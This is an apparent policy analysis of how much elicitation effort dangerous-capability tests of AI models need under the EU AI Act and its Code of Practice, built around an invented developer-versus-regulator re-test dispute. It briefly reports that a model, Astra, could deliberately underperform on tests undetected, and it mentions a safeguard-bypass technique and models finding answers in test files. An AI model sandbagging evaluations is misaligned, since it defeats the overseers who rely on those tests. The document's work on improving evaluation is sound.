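# Fixed elicitation protocols as a baseline for disputes over AI capability testing

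## Elicitation, under-elicitation and the dispute over adequate testing

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do things that would help someone cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or producing a biological weapon. Developers run them before releasing their most advanced models, and some governments now run their own. The results influence whether a model goes on sale and with what safeguards. But the results depend on how hard the testers work to draw out the capability, so two competent teams can report very different numbers for the same model. If a regulator's team finds more capability than the developer did, someone has to decide whether the developer's test was good enough. A code of practice or technical standard could try to settle that in advance by prescribing a minimum effort.

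### What a capability test measures

In its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a ten-member government network, defines an evaluation as a set of tasks presented to a model. A cyber evaluation might consist of 100 small programs or networks, each with a planted weakness and a hidden string of text that the model can reach only by exploiting that weakness. Software checks whether the model returned the string, and the score is the number of tasks solved. Developers and regulators use such scores to judge whether a system is safe to deploy, as *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes.

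To turn a score into a decision, a developer needs a threshold, a level of capability above which it commits to stronger safeguards or holds the model back. OpenAI announced on August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that after internal tests it could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached the level of cyber capability its own rules call Critical. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) placed the released model at that level and described the added protections, including stricter isolation, encryption of the model's files and monitoring of everything the model did with tools inside the company. The card explains the Critical level by what Astra can do "with the right tools and access". The threshold therefore assumes a properly equipped model, and a test without the right tools could fail to show that the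 model has reached it.

A threshold of this kind concerns the best a model can do rather than its average performance, because an attacker may need only one working exploit. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes the best case as what an AI agent can accomplish when it has enough resources to work around incidental failures. Testers choose which of the two to measure. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, the company runs capability tests at the models' maximum reasoning effort to get an upper bound, and runs its other safety tests at the lowest settings, where most use takes place. The capability results may not be a true upper bound, because reasoning effort is one setting among many and a tester with better tools might get more out of the same model.

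### How effort changes the score

*Elicitation* is the technical work of bringing out what a model can do. The British AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the usual techniques. Testers write prompts that get the model to break a problem into parts. They give it tools such as a command line, so that it can run a program instead of guessing what the program would do. They generate several answers and keep the best, or have several copies of the model criticise one another. They also build a *scaffold*, software around the model that lets it plan, use tools and work through many steps. A crude scaffold may stop at the first error message, while a better one feeds the error back to the model so that it can try another approach. Training the model further can bring out more of what it can do.

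Allowing repeated attempts raises the chance that a model passes a test, without any change to the model. If it solves a task with probability p on each independent try, it solves the task at least once in k tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model with a 10% chance of success on each try will therefore fail 90% of single-attempt tests but pass about 65% of ten-attempt tests. The AI Security Institute cites research that puts the combined gain from elicitation techniques on a par with a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute.

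A score therefore depends on both the model and the test. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, lists five things a result depends on: the model, the elicitation procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model (who might misuse the system, and for what) and the way the tester samples the model's answers. A change in any of the last four can change the score even if the model stays the same. So a capability claim without its elicitation conditions is really a claim about a testing configuration, as Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) put it in *Frontier Lag*, their audit of published AI studies.

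*Under-elicitation* is testing that reports less capability than the model has because the tester did too little to bring it out. Nobody can detect it from the score alone, since a weak model and a weak test can produce the same low number. In Kaur's method, a procedure succeeds with probability q₁ if the model is dangerous and q₀ if its risk is acceptable, so each failure multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀). With Kaur's illustrative values of 0.9 and 0.1, the factor is one ninth, and a single failed campaign is strong reassurance. If q₁ is only 0.15, as it might be for a half-hearted test, and q₀ is unchanged, the factor is 0.94 and the failure gives almost no reassurance. A low score is therefore informative only to the extent that the same test would have produced a high score with a capable model.

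Successes are stronger evidence than failures. According to Kaur, if a procedure has a 5% chance of registering a false success, a reproduced success multiplies the odds that the model is capable by 20. So when a regulator finds more capability than the developer did, the finding is hard to dismiss as evidence about the model. It is harder to determine whether the finding is also evidence about the developer's diligence.

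A low score can also have causes other than low effort. Safeguards can make a model refuse tasks it could do, so developers sometimes test a "helpful-only" version with little or no training to refuse. A hosting company can serve a degraded copy of the model. A model can even underperform on purpose, and OpenAI found that Astra could do so undetected when testers pushed it to. High scores can mislead too, so a regulator's higher score still needs checking. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that testers may tune their methods too closely to the test questions, and that models sometimes find answers online or in files left in the test environment.

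How much elicitation is enough depends partly on the *misuse actor*, the person or group whose harmful use the test is meant to anticipate. Misuse actors differ widely in technical skill, subject knowledge and access to computing power. A lone amateur may get no further than a simple prompt, while a well-funded criminal group can build its own scaffold and pay for thousands of attempts. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science accordingly says that elicitation need only aim at the level relevant to the test's purpose, which is not always the upper limit of a model's abilities.

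### Protocols and their legal effect

A *re-test* here means a later evaluation of the same model by a regulator or an expert the regulator appoints. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) explains that since August 2026 the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has had enforceable powers to demand information about the most capable general-purpose models, evaluate them itself and, if necessary, restrict their availability.

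An *elicitation protocol* is a written procedure that states the techniques, budgets, access, staff and time a capability test must use. Written guidance on elicitation has existed for some years. METR (2024), a research group that evaluates AI models, published an example protocol for risks from models acting autonomously, with guidelines on elicitation. The AI Security Institute's checklist for its own researchers includes setting a baseline, running a pilot study and exhausting the prompting techniques that might help. The institute calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and treats the more creative parts of its checklist as evolving norms. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments on draft voluntary guidance from NIST, the American standards agency, describes consistent evaluation practices as only beginning to emerge.

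If a protocol became part of a code or standard, its effect would depend on the legal status that lawmakers gave it. A rule that testers must allow ten attempts per task, for example, could be a *floor*, a minimum that every developer must meet but that does not by itself prove compliance. A developer that allowed three attempts would have broken the rule, and one that allowed ten might still have tested badly in some other way. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* works more like a floor. Its Safety and Security chapter, published in July 2025, repeatedly asks for "at least" a certain standard and states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the law.

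The same ten-attempt rule could instead carry a *safe harbor*, a legal rule that protects a developer from some or all liability if it followed a stated procedure. A developer that allowed ten attempts would stay protected even if a later test found much more capability. A *rebuttable presumption* lies between these options. The authorities treat the developer as compliant until the other side proves otherwise, so ten attempts would shift the burden of proof without settling the dispute. The value of the protection depends on the liability that a developer would otherwise face. In the United States that may well mean private lawsuits, since *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes tort liability, the law of compensation for wrongful injury, as the country's default mechanism for governing advanced AI. In the EU it also means enforcement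 by the AI Office.

In disputes over elicitation, a "safe harbor" would protect a developer from the consequences of its own test if it had followed the testing procedure. The phrase has other meanings in AI policy. One is a proposed promise by developers not to sue or shut out independent researchers who test their models in good faith. Under a commitment of this type in the European Commission's Code, signatories agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against outside evaluators who meet certain conditions, such as not deliberately disrupting the model's availability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses the phrase for reduced penalties or immunity when a company discovers a violation through systematic auditing, discloses it promptly and corrects it.

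### An invented dispute

Arguments over what a test shows have already had commercial consequences. In June 2026 a US export-control directive suspended foreign nationals' access to two models made by the developer Anthropic, which then disabled both for all customers to comply. As Anthropic understood it, the directive was prompted by a technique for bypassing a model's safeguards that amounted to asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. The company replied that other public models could find the same flaws without any such technique. The government lifted the directive on June 30, after its own researchers tested the safeguards. Riegler and colleagues read the affair as a disagreement about measurement, because there was no shared way to measure how much capability the technique added.

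That quarrel was about safeguards as much as capability, and many of its details remain contested, so an invented case shows the problem more clearly. Suppose a developer sets its own safety threshold at 50 tasks solved out of 100 cyber tasks, then tests a new model on them. Six months later, a regulator re-tests the same model on the same tasks with more effort. In the table, a token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of one, and the token budget limits how much the model can read and write while it works.

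| Invented case | Developer's test | Regulator's re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Simple | Better |
| Attempts per task | 1 | 10 |
| Tokens per task | 2 million | 50 million |
| Tasks solved, out of 100 | 22 | 61 |

The developer's result is 28 tasks below the threshold and the regulator's is 11 above it. The regulator changed the scaffold, the number of attempts and the token budget all at once, so the 39 additional tasks cannot be attributed to any one change. The scores also do not show whether the better scaffold existed when the developer ran its test, or whether a careful developer would have used 25 times as many tokens. Both scores might be accurate, since the lower could be roughly what a casual user gets from the model and the higher what a well-equipped group gets.

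The numbers of attempts are realistic. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a table compiled by an advocacy group, lists what eight developers disclosed about elicitation for one model each. Anthropic reported results over five attempts in some virology tests, OpenAI over 12 attempts in some cyber tests, and Google DeepMind over 10 to 50 in its own cyber tests. The entry for each of the other five companies is "Not Mentioned", though some of them may have done more than they published.

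The regulator's score cannot by itself settle whether the developer's first test was adequate, because a third tester with a still larger budget might reach 75 and make the regulator look careless too. That judgment needs a prior standard of effort, and there are three main candidates. Under a fixed protocol, a code or technical standard prescribes the techniques and budgets in advance, and a developer that used them has tested adequately and gets a safe harbor. Under an open duty, the law prescribes no budgets but requires the developer to test at the state of the art, meaning the forefront of research and technology at the time and not merely accepted good practice. Under the developer's own protocol, each company publishes beforehand how it will test, and the regulator checks whether it did so.

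## What EU law fixes about elicitation and what it leaves to judgment

EU law gives some support to each of the three candidates. The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), adopted in 2024, puts special duties on providers (usually the developers) of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". These are the most capable models, whose effects on health, safety or public security could spread across the Union. Paragraph 1(a) of *Article 55*, reproduced online at artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires these providers to evaluate their models "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art".

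### One phrase, two standards

Both sides of the invented dispute could rely on that phrase. The developer, which solved 22 tasks, would stress "standardised protocols" and argue that if the field had a written procedure and the developer followed it, the developer complied with the Act, whatever a later tester found. The regulator, which solved 61, would stress "reflecting the state of the art" and argue that if better scaffolds were already in use when the developer ran its test, the procedure was out of date and following it was no defence.

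The wording slightly favours the regulator. "Reflecting" qualifies "protocols and tools", so on a plain reading an outdated protocol fails the test even if the whole industry uses it. But the wording also limits what a regulator can demand. A powerful technique known only to the laboratory that invented it is at the forefront of the field, but is hard to call a standardised protocol.

Article 55 does not specify who should standardise the protocols or how often they should be revised. It also sets no date for judging the state of the art, a gap that matters most in the hypothetical case because the two tests are six months apart. The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

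A protocol could settle whether the developer tested properly, but even a perfect one would not cover everything in the article. Paragraph 1(b) separately obliges the developer to assess and mitigate systemic risks. A developer whose first test was faultless would still have to deal with the risk once somebody showed that the model could solve 61 tasks, and the protocol would not settle what the developer must do next.

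### What a code, a standard and other means are worth

Article 55(2) offers three ways to show compliance, and they differ in legal weight.

| Route | Effect under Article 55(2) | What it would give the developer in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Code of practice | The developer may rely on it to demonstrate compliance, until a harmonised standard appears | A recognised argument, which the Commission can still reject |
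| Harmonised standard | Presumption of conformity, as far as the standard covers the duty | Protection on the points covered |
| Other means | The developer must demonstrate that its means are adequate, and the Commission assesses them | No head start |

A *harmonised standard* is a European technical standard that a standards body adopts at the Commission's request. Meeting one creates a presumption of compliance, but only for the parts of the duty that the standard covers. This presumption is the nearest thing in Article 55 to a safe harbor. Suppose a standard prescribed ten attempts per task and a token budget but did not cover further training of the model. A developer that met both numbers would be presumed compliant on attempts and tokens, but the regulator could still argue that the developer should have trained the model further.

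Under the third route, a company that has not signed the Code can use its own testing protocol if it can persuade the Commission that the protocol is adequate. Publishing the protocol in advance might make that easier, but Article 55 attaches no legal benefit to doing so.

The EU's amendments to the AI Act took effect on July 27, 2026, and mainly delayed obligations, eased requirements for some businesses and added prohibitions, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a client alert from the law firm White & Case. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows no changes to the testing duty in Article 55 or to the articles on evaluations, corrective measures and fines.

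One amendment does bear on elicitation. Article 56(6) used to allow the Commission to formally approve a code of practice and give it "general validity" across the Union. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) removed that power. According to its recital 41, formal approval is not strictly necessary because codes have "limited legal effect" and do not grant a presumption of conformity. The Commission must still assess whether a code covers the obligations and publish the result. Article 55(2) still mentions "an approved code of practice", although the approval procedure no longer exists. Recital 41 addresses this by stating that developers should be able to rely on codes that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

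Writing a fixed protocol of ten attempts and 50 million tokens into the Code would not create a safe harbor, because the Code cannot confer one. That would take a harmonised standard or a change to the Act itself. Under Article 56(9) in Osborne Clarke's text, if the AI Office finds a code inadequate, the Commission may lay down "common rules" for carrying out the Article 55 duties. Those rules could include an elicitation protocol and would be law instead of a voluntary commitment, but the paragraph attaches no presumption to them either.

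### Appendix 3 of the Code, clause by clause

Appendix 3 of the Code sets out the detailed requirements for signatories. They cover the full risk assessment that a signatory carries out before placing a model on the market, and again if something later undermines the case for the model's safety. The European Commission's text exempts the quicker checks that signatories run during development, so a weak mid-training test does not by itself breach the appendix.

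Some of the requirements relevant to elicitation contain a number, some oblige the developer to match something outside the test, and the rest use an open term such as "adequate".

| Requirement | Kind | What the text fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific rigour (3.1) | Open standard | Results must be accurate, informative about real conditions and reproducible |
| Level of elicitation (3.2) | Open standard | "At least state-of-the-art" techniques that minimise under-elicitation and deception by the model |
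| Misuse actors (3.2) | Comparison | At least match the elicitation ability of the relevant misuse actors |
| Expected use (3.2) | Comparison | At least match the scaffolds and tools of expected products |
| Team (3.4) | Open standard with sample qualifications | For example a relevant PhD, or three years' relevant work |
| Access to the model (3.4) | Open standard | "Adequate", including a version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate |
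| Time (3.4) | Number, given as an example | At least 20 business days suits most risks and methods |
| Computing power, staff, engineering (3.4) | Open standard | "Adequate" |
| External evaluators (3.5) | Open standard with exceptions | Adequately qualified and independent, unless the model is similar to a safe one or a search fails |

The appendix gives only three figures, all as illustrations: the three years of experience, the 20 business days for testing, and another 20 business days for advertising for an external evaluator. None of them concerns attempts, tokens or money, which is what the two testers in the invented case disagreed about.

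#### The state of the art

The central clause of Appendix 3.2 sets an open but demanding standard. The Code's glossary defines "best practice" as the methods that developers of such models accept among themselves as the best at a given time, and the state of the art has to go beyond that. A developer therefore cannot defend allowing a single attempt per task by showing that its competitors did the same.

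The clause names settings that a tester can change: computing power during the test, rate limits, scaffolding, tools, further training and prompt engineering. But it introduces them with "such as", whereas elsewhere the Code uses "including", which the glossary defines as introducing a minimum set. The techniques in Appendix 3.2 are therefore examples, and a developer does not break the clause merely by skipping further training. It would still have to explain why its other techniques were enough to "minimise" the risk of under-elicitation.

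"Minimise" has no obvious stopping point, because another million tokens might always bring out a little more capability. Two recitals in the Code support limits on the effort required. One says that effort should be proportionate to the risk. The other says that signatories will often need state-of-the-art methods, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule the risk out. That exception makes sense for a weak model that fails every relevant task by a wide margin, but it is little help in a close case, where the regulator would be objecting to the use of a less advanced method.

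The glossary also defines elicitation, as work that allows accurate measurement of the full range of capabilities "that can likely be attained". The definition does not specify who would attain them, so it does not settle whether 22 tasks or 61 is the accurate measurement.

#### The two comparisons

Appendix 3.2 sets part of the standard by requiring a signatory to "at least" match the elicitation ability of the misuse actors relevant to its risk scenario. But signatories write the scenarios themselves, under a separate measure that asks only for "appropriate" ones. A developer that describes a lone amateur has only a low standard to meet, so a dispute over the test could turn into a dispute over the scenario. Even when the scenario is agreed, someone has to estimate what the actor could do.

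The comparison with expected use is easier to check. The developer must match the scaffolds and tools in products that it plans or is considering for the model, and those already in use with similar models if it knows of them and cannot rule out similar use of its own model. If the developer in the invented case was about to sell a coding assistant built on the better scaffold, testing with the simple one would have fallen short of this clause. The regulator could show this from product plans and release dates, without proving anything about the forefront of research. This looks like the requirement in Appendix 3 that could most often decide a case on documents alone.

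#### Time, resources and outside evaluators

The figure of 20 business days is a benchmark against which developers can explain how much time they allowed. A developer that gave its team eight days would need a good reason, perhaps that the method was already running and needed no adaptation. Allowing 20 days follows the example but doesn't show that the testing was adequate, since the wording covers "most" risks and methods and a novel test may need longer. The number of days is also a poor measure of effort, because a team can spend four weeks running a poor scaffold.

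The Code partly defines "adequate" computing power by requiring that it allow sufficiently long runs, parallel execution and re-runs. The engineering budget must allow staff to inspect results and fix software bugs or refusals that might artificially lower the score. A developer whose computing budget covered only one short run, and who never looked at why the model failed 78 tasks, would have difficulty meeting these requirements. But the requirements would not tell a developer with a respectable budget of 2 million tokens per task whether it needed 5 million or 50 million.

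Appendix 3.5 also requires independent evaluators to test the model before release, with adequate access, information and time. There are two exceptions. The first covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which depends partly on a comparison of benchmark scores. The second covers a developer that searched early for evaluators and found nobody qualified, but that developer must take the added uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. External testing could prevent some disputes by exposing a weak test early, though the external evaluators work to the same open-ended standards as the developer's own team.

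#### What the drafters could have written instead

Other parts of the Code are more definite than Appendix 3, so the drafters had alternatives to its open wording. Measure 8.1, on who inside a company is responsible for risk, lists a set of arrangements and presumes that a signatory has fulfilled the measure if it adopts them as appropriate. Appendix 4, on security, names specific protections, such as encryption with at least 256-bit security, and allows a signatory to depart from many of them if an alternative achieves the same objective. The glossary gives a budget and team size for one kind of outside attacker. An elicitation clause could likewise list techniques and budgets and presume that a developer using them had met Appendix 3.2, or it could require them unless the developer showed that something else worked as well.

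Such a presumption would apply only within the Code. It would help a signatory show that it had kept its commitments, but under the Code's own terms, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. Under one recital, the Code is also to be interpreted in light of its purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risk. That would count against a developer that followed a list to the letter but missed an obvious way to bring out a capability.

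The AI Act encourages a more measurable approach. Under Article 56(4), codes should contain commitments or measures, "including key performance indicators as appropriate". The second draft of the Code included such indicators, but the third dropped them. The final Safety and Security chapter has none for elicitation, an omission that the words "as appropriate" leave room for.

### The paper trail

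Where the Code does not specify how much effort to put into elicitation, it requires signatories to provide records and reasons. A signatory must give the AI Office a report on the model that describes how it ran and scored its evaluations and how it elicited the model. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five samples might well show that a scaffold kept stopping at the first error, but they will not show whether it was the best available.

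Under Measure 10.1, signatories must also keep their justifications for choosing a particular best practice, state-of-the-art method or more innovative method if they rely on it to show adherence. They must keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. In the invented case, a note written at the time of the test, recording that the team tried three scaffolds and found no gain beyond 2 million tokens, would be much better evidence of diligence than an explanation written after the regulator's result arrived.

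The Code also allows for some remaining under-elicitation. When signatories decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must add a safety margin. The European Commission's text lists under-elicitation among the uncertainties this margin should take into account, but doesn't specify how large the margin should be. With a threshold of 50 tasks and a score of 22, any margin up to 27 tasks would have left the model below the threshold. The regulator's re-test found 39 more. A developer could have chosen a margin that large only if it had some evidence of how far its own tests usually fall short.

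The six months between the tests also matter because a signatory must update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its safety case. One listed example is a material improvement in the state of the art in evaluation methods. If the better scaffold did not exist at the time of the first test, that test may have been adequate, but the developer may still be at fault for failing to reassess the model. A signatory must also update its reports on its most capable models every six months, except for a model whose capabilities, tendencies and available tools have not changed. For an unchanged model, the trigger would have to be the new method, and experts could easily disagree about when an improvement became material.

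### From a re-test to a fine

The AI Office can evaluate models itself, without waiting for a developer to update anything. This power has applied since August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*. The European Commission's *Article 92*, the official online text, allows the Office to use it either to assess compliance with the Act, if the information the developer has supplied is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, in particular after a warning from the Act's scientific panel.

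A re-test to check compliance has to provide evidence about the developer's diligence, whereas a re-test to investigate systemic risks only has to establish what the model can do. Article 92 does not require the AI Office to run the two kinds of test differently.

The remedies partly separate the question of a model's risk from the question of whether its developer tested it adequately. Under Article 93 of the Act, in Osborne Clarke's text, the Commission can request mitigation measures if its evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. It can also request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model where necessary and appropriate. Neither request requires a finding that the developer's test was inadequate. The developer of the 22-task model might therefore have to add safeguards even if everyone agreed it had tested conscientiously.

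Oddly, the provision on measures to bring a developer into compliance names Articles 53 and 54 but not Article 55. The Commission can use it to demand better documentation of testing, which Article 53 covers, but the text gives no express power to order a better test. A dispute can also end without a ruling on the original test if the developer offers commitments to mitigate the risk and the Commission makes them binding and declares that there are no further grounds for action.

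Diligence bears directly on fines, because Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a developer that "intentionally or negligently" infringed the Act. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must take account of commitments made in a code of practice when it sets the amount, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

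Under current law, a written protocol might be most useful in disputes over negligence. A developer that used a widely accepted protocol could argue that it took reasonable care even if its test turned out to be inadequate, and it would not need a presumption of conformity to do so. However, the Act does not define careful elicitation, and the Code's definition of the state of the art deliberately goes beyond what the industry accepts. A court might find that a company fell short of the state of the art without being negligent.

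#### The regulator's own test

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on July 20, sets out the procedure for re-tests. The Commission can issue a decision requiring access through the model's programming interface, and to the source code, the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and the infrastructure that hosts it. This can include every level of access that the developer's own employees have, and more. The developer must not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission can set minimum speeds for the service. It can also require the developer to switch off logging as far as necessary to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality.

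The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing, who can come from an open call, a standing list or the scientific panel. The Commission must consider their ties to any developer, including contracts over at least the previous 12 months. The developer under test can object, giving reasons.

The regulation gives details on access and independence but prescribes no method, level of effort or duration for the Commission's own tests. The access must be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation, but this requirement doesn't limit how much effort the Commission puts into elicitation, so it could use one attempt per task or 1,000. Article 92 had called for "detailed arrangements and the conditions for the evaluations", so the regulation could perhaps have included a testing protocol. Without one, the Commission can exceed any effort the developer made, and no rule requires it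 to repeat the developer's test first or to show how much each extra technique added.

If the Commission then plans to impose a fine, it must send the developer preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written answer, though the developer can ask for more time. The answer can be up to 50 pages, with evidence in annexes. The Code's example of adequate time for an evaluation is 20 business days, or four weeks, so a developer given only the minimum would have less time to answer a re-test than the Code suggests for running one.

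The developer also needs to know what the regulator did. It receives the documents mentioned in the findings, redacted for confidentiality, and its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see more under strict terms. The right of access does not cover the Commission's internal documents, and the regulation does not specify whether these include the regulator's scaffold or the transcripts of its test runs. Without the scaffold and transcripts, a developer would find it difficult to separate the effect of the better scaffold from that of the extra attempts.

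In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before any of this, including keeping a model off the market. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, and an infringement must appear likely at first sight. A striking re-test result might be enough to establish the danger, but it is less clear that it would establish the infringement, for the same reason that 61 tasks do not prove the first test was careless.

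The long time limits for fines make hindsight a problem. Under its regulation, the European Commission has five years from the conduct in question to impose a fine. Steps such as a request for access to the model restart this period, up to a general maximum of ten years. A re-test in the fourth year could use tools that nobody had imagined at the time of the original test. The regulation does not require the Commission to make allowance for that, although the requirement of intent or negligence should protect a developer that could not have known. The Commission can also reopen a closed case if its decision rested on incomplete or misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly.

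#### Enforcement so far

The first information requests went out in August 2026, and inquiries into incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic followed in October. Neither step is a finding that a developer under-elicited a model. Under the Act, a request for information comes before any re-test to assess compliance. An inquiry into an incident starts from something a model did. It could lead to a dispute over elicitation, which concerns what a test failed to show, if the incident revealed a capability that the developer had reported as absent. The AI Office would then need to decide what "at least state-of-the-art" elicitation had required on the day of the test.

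## The case for a fixed protocol with a safe harbor

Supporters of a fixed protocol want lawmakers or standards bodies to decide in advance what adequate elicitation requires, so that the AI Office does not have to work it out years after a developer's test. Suppose a protocol in the invented case had required ten attempts per task, 10 million tokens and a scaffold that passes error messages back to the model. The developer used one attempt and 2 million tokens, so it would have fallen short. If it had met all three requirements, its test would have counted as adequate, even though the regulator later solved 61 tasks with 50 million tokens.

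The safe harbor would protect developers only from penalties for poor testing, since the EU's remedies for a risky model apply whether or not the developer was careless. Supporters can therefore accept that no written procedure finds everything and still argue that a company should know what testing is required before anyone punishes it for doing too little.

### What a protocol would change for each side

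A developer that knows the required budget can reserve the computing time, plan its launch around the test and stop when it has finished, whereas an open-ended duty to test has no set stopping point.

The regulator could check compliance with most of a fixed protocol from the test logs, by counting attempts and tokens and confirming which scaffold the developer ran. Checking other requirements, such as whether the scaffold worked properly, would take more than counting. But proving a breach of an open-ended duty is much harder. The regulator has to establish which scaffolds existed at the time, whether the developer should have known about them and how much they would have improved the model's performance, and then defend its answers against the developer's own experts.

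A protocol would also limit hindsight bias. Once somebody has solved 61 tasks with a better scaffold, that scaffold looks like an obvious thing to have tried. Under a protocol, the regulator would compare the logs with a document written before both tests. This would also address the legal concern about fair notice.

Without a common protocol, a company can also be penalized for testing more thoroughly than its rivals. Suppose two developers train equally capable models, and both treat 50 solved tasks as the threshold for stronger safeguards. One allows a single attempt per task and launches after its model solves 22. The other allows more attempts, finds that its model solves 61, and has to delay its launch. Unless a regulator happens to re-test the first model, only the more careful company is delayed, and it has also paid for the extra testing. A common protocol would make both companies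 run the same test, so similar models would face similar consequences.

### When to pay for defining a duty

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow treated the choice between a definite rule and an open-ended standard as partly a question of timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, whereas a court or regulator decides what a standard requires afterwards. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard. In either case, somebody has to work out what speed is too dangerous. Lawmakers do this once when they set a speed limit, but under the ban drivers have to guess and courts have to decide over and over.

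Rules therefore usually cost more to create, while standards cost more to interpret and apply. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to follow the law if finding out what a rule requires costs them less than predicting a later judgment.

The choice between a fixed protocol and an open duty depends heavily on how often the same question comes up. As a simplification, suppose a protocol costs F more to write than an open duty but saves s each time a developer plans a test or a regulator reviews one. It pays for itself once it has been used more than F/s times. With invented figures of €5 million for F and €50,000 for s, that is more than 100 uses.

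Kaplow separates this question of timing from the question of detail, so a rule can be complicated and a standard can be simple. Lawmakers could set different budgets for different risks, misuse actors and kinds of task, and the protocol would still be a rule because developers would know the budgets in advance. Critics of a fixed protocol often have a cruder one in mind, such as 10 million tokens for every task and every model, which would waste money on weak models and require too little testing of strong ones. More detail makes the rule fit better, but it also raises F. Whether anyone could choose good numbers is a separate question.

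### Does the argument hold for a handful of developers?

Millions of drivers use a speed limit, but the chairs of the group that drafted the Code's Safety and Security chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under it, according to a statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. On the face of it, an expensive rule is hard to justify for so few users.

The number of sets of tests is a better measure than the number of companies, because each company tests repeatedly. Ten developers that each release three models a year and test each one for four kinds of risk would run 120 sets of tests a year. On the invented figures above, a protocol covering all of them would pay for itself in ten months. If it needed replacing every three months, each version would be used only 30 times and would have to save about €167,000 per use to cover its cost. Disputes would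 be much rarer than tests, so most of the savings would have to come from easier planning and routine checking.

The tests would also have to be similar, and here the argument is weaker. Attempts and tokens are natural units for an automated cyber test, but they would mean little in a trial of whether a model helps novices do laboratory work, where the result depends on the participants, the tasks and the comparison group. With separate protocols for the four risks, each would be used about 30 times a year. If each protocol also cost €5 million, it would take more than three years to pay for itself and might well be out of date by then.

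Kaplow's point about behaviour is also weaker for large companies. Unlike an ordinary driver trying to work out what "excessive" means, a frontier developer can easily afford lawyers and testing experts. But no adviser can tell it which scaffold a regulator will build two years from now, and even one unclear case could lead to a fine of 3% of worldwide turnover.

With so few companies, one published ruling on an open duty could also guide all the others, so the duty might become something like a rule without anyone drafting a protocol. The first company to face a dispute would bear the cost of getting that ruling. On balance, Kaplow's analysis supports a protocol fairly well for routine, automated tests that every developer runs on every model. For rare or unusual tests, writing the rule in advance probably isn't worth it.

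### What discretion costs the regulator

A calculation of this kind needs some evidence that discretion causes problems in practice. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published by the research organisation GovAI in October 2026, provides some. Existing requirements leave providers considerable discretion over how they evaluate, document and communicate biological risks. According to GovAI, differences in methods, baselines and reporting formats make the results hard to compare across companies, which makes it harder to determine whether a company has assessed its model's risks adequately.

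A difference in the number of attempts allowed could by itself badly distort a comparison. If two developers tested identical models, one might report a success rate of 5% from single attempts and the other about 40% from ten. A reader who saw only the percentages could conclude that the second model was eight times as capable.

Tests of safeguards have a similar problem. Sudarshan and Righetti's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* (2026) notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models.

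GovAI proposes milder remedies than a fixed protocol with legal protection. Its priorities include a standardised format for reporting biological uplift (the extra help a model gives) and a named response for each capability threshold. Some of its nine recommendations would need new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code. A common format would show that one company allowed one attempt and another allowed ten, but not which number was adequate. Showing the difference might be enough for a regulator that only wants to compare companies.

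GovAI also found that evaluations have concentrated on ordinary public release and have less consistently covered settings such as trusted access programs, in which selected users get different access. This is a problem for a fixed protocol, because if its drafters considered only ordinary release, every developer could follow it and miss the same risk.

### How strong the protection could be

Without a safe harbor, compliance counts in American tort law but usually isn't decisive. Courts ordinarily treat regulations as minimum requirements, so a company that followed every applicable regulation can still lose a negligence case if a jury finds that a reasonable company would have done more. Under California's general duty, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes it, people are responsible for injuries that result from their "want of ordinary care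 or skill". The Consumer Attorneys of California, a lawyers' association that opposed the bill, told the committee that courts can already consider whether a defendant complied with industry standards or reasonable safety practices.

So even a protocol without legal status would help a developer that had followed it. A safe harbor would help more, though how much more would depend on its form.

| Form | Effect if the developer followed the protocol | What the regulator's 61 tasks could then do |
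|---|---|---|
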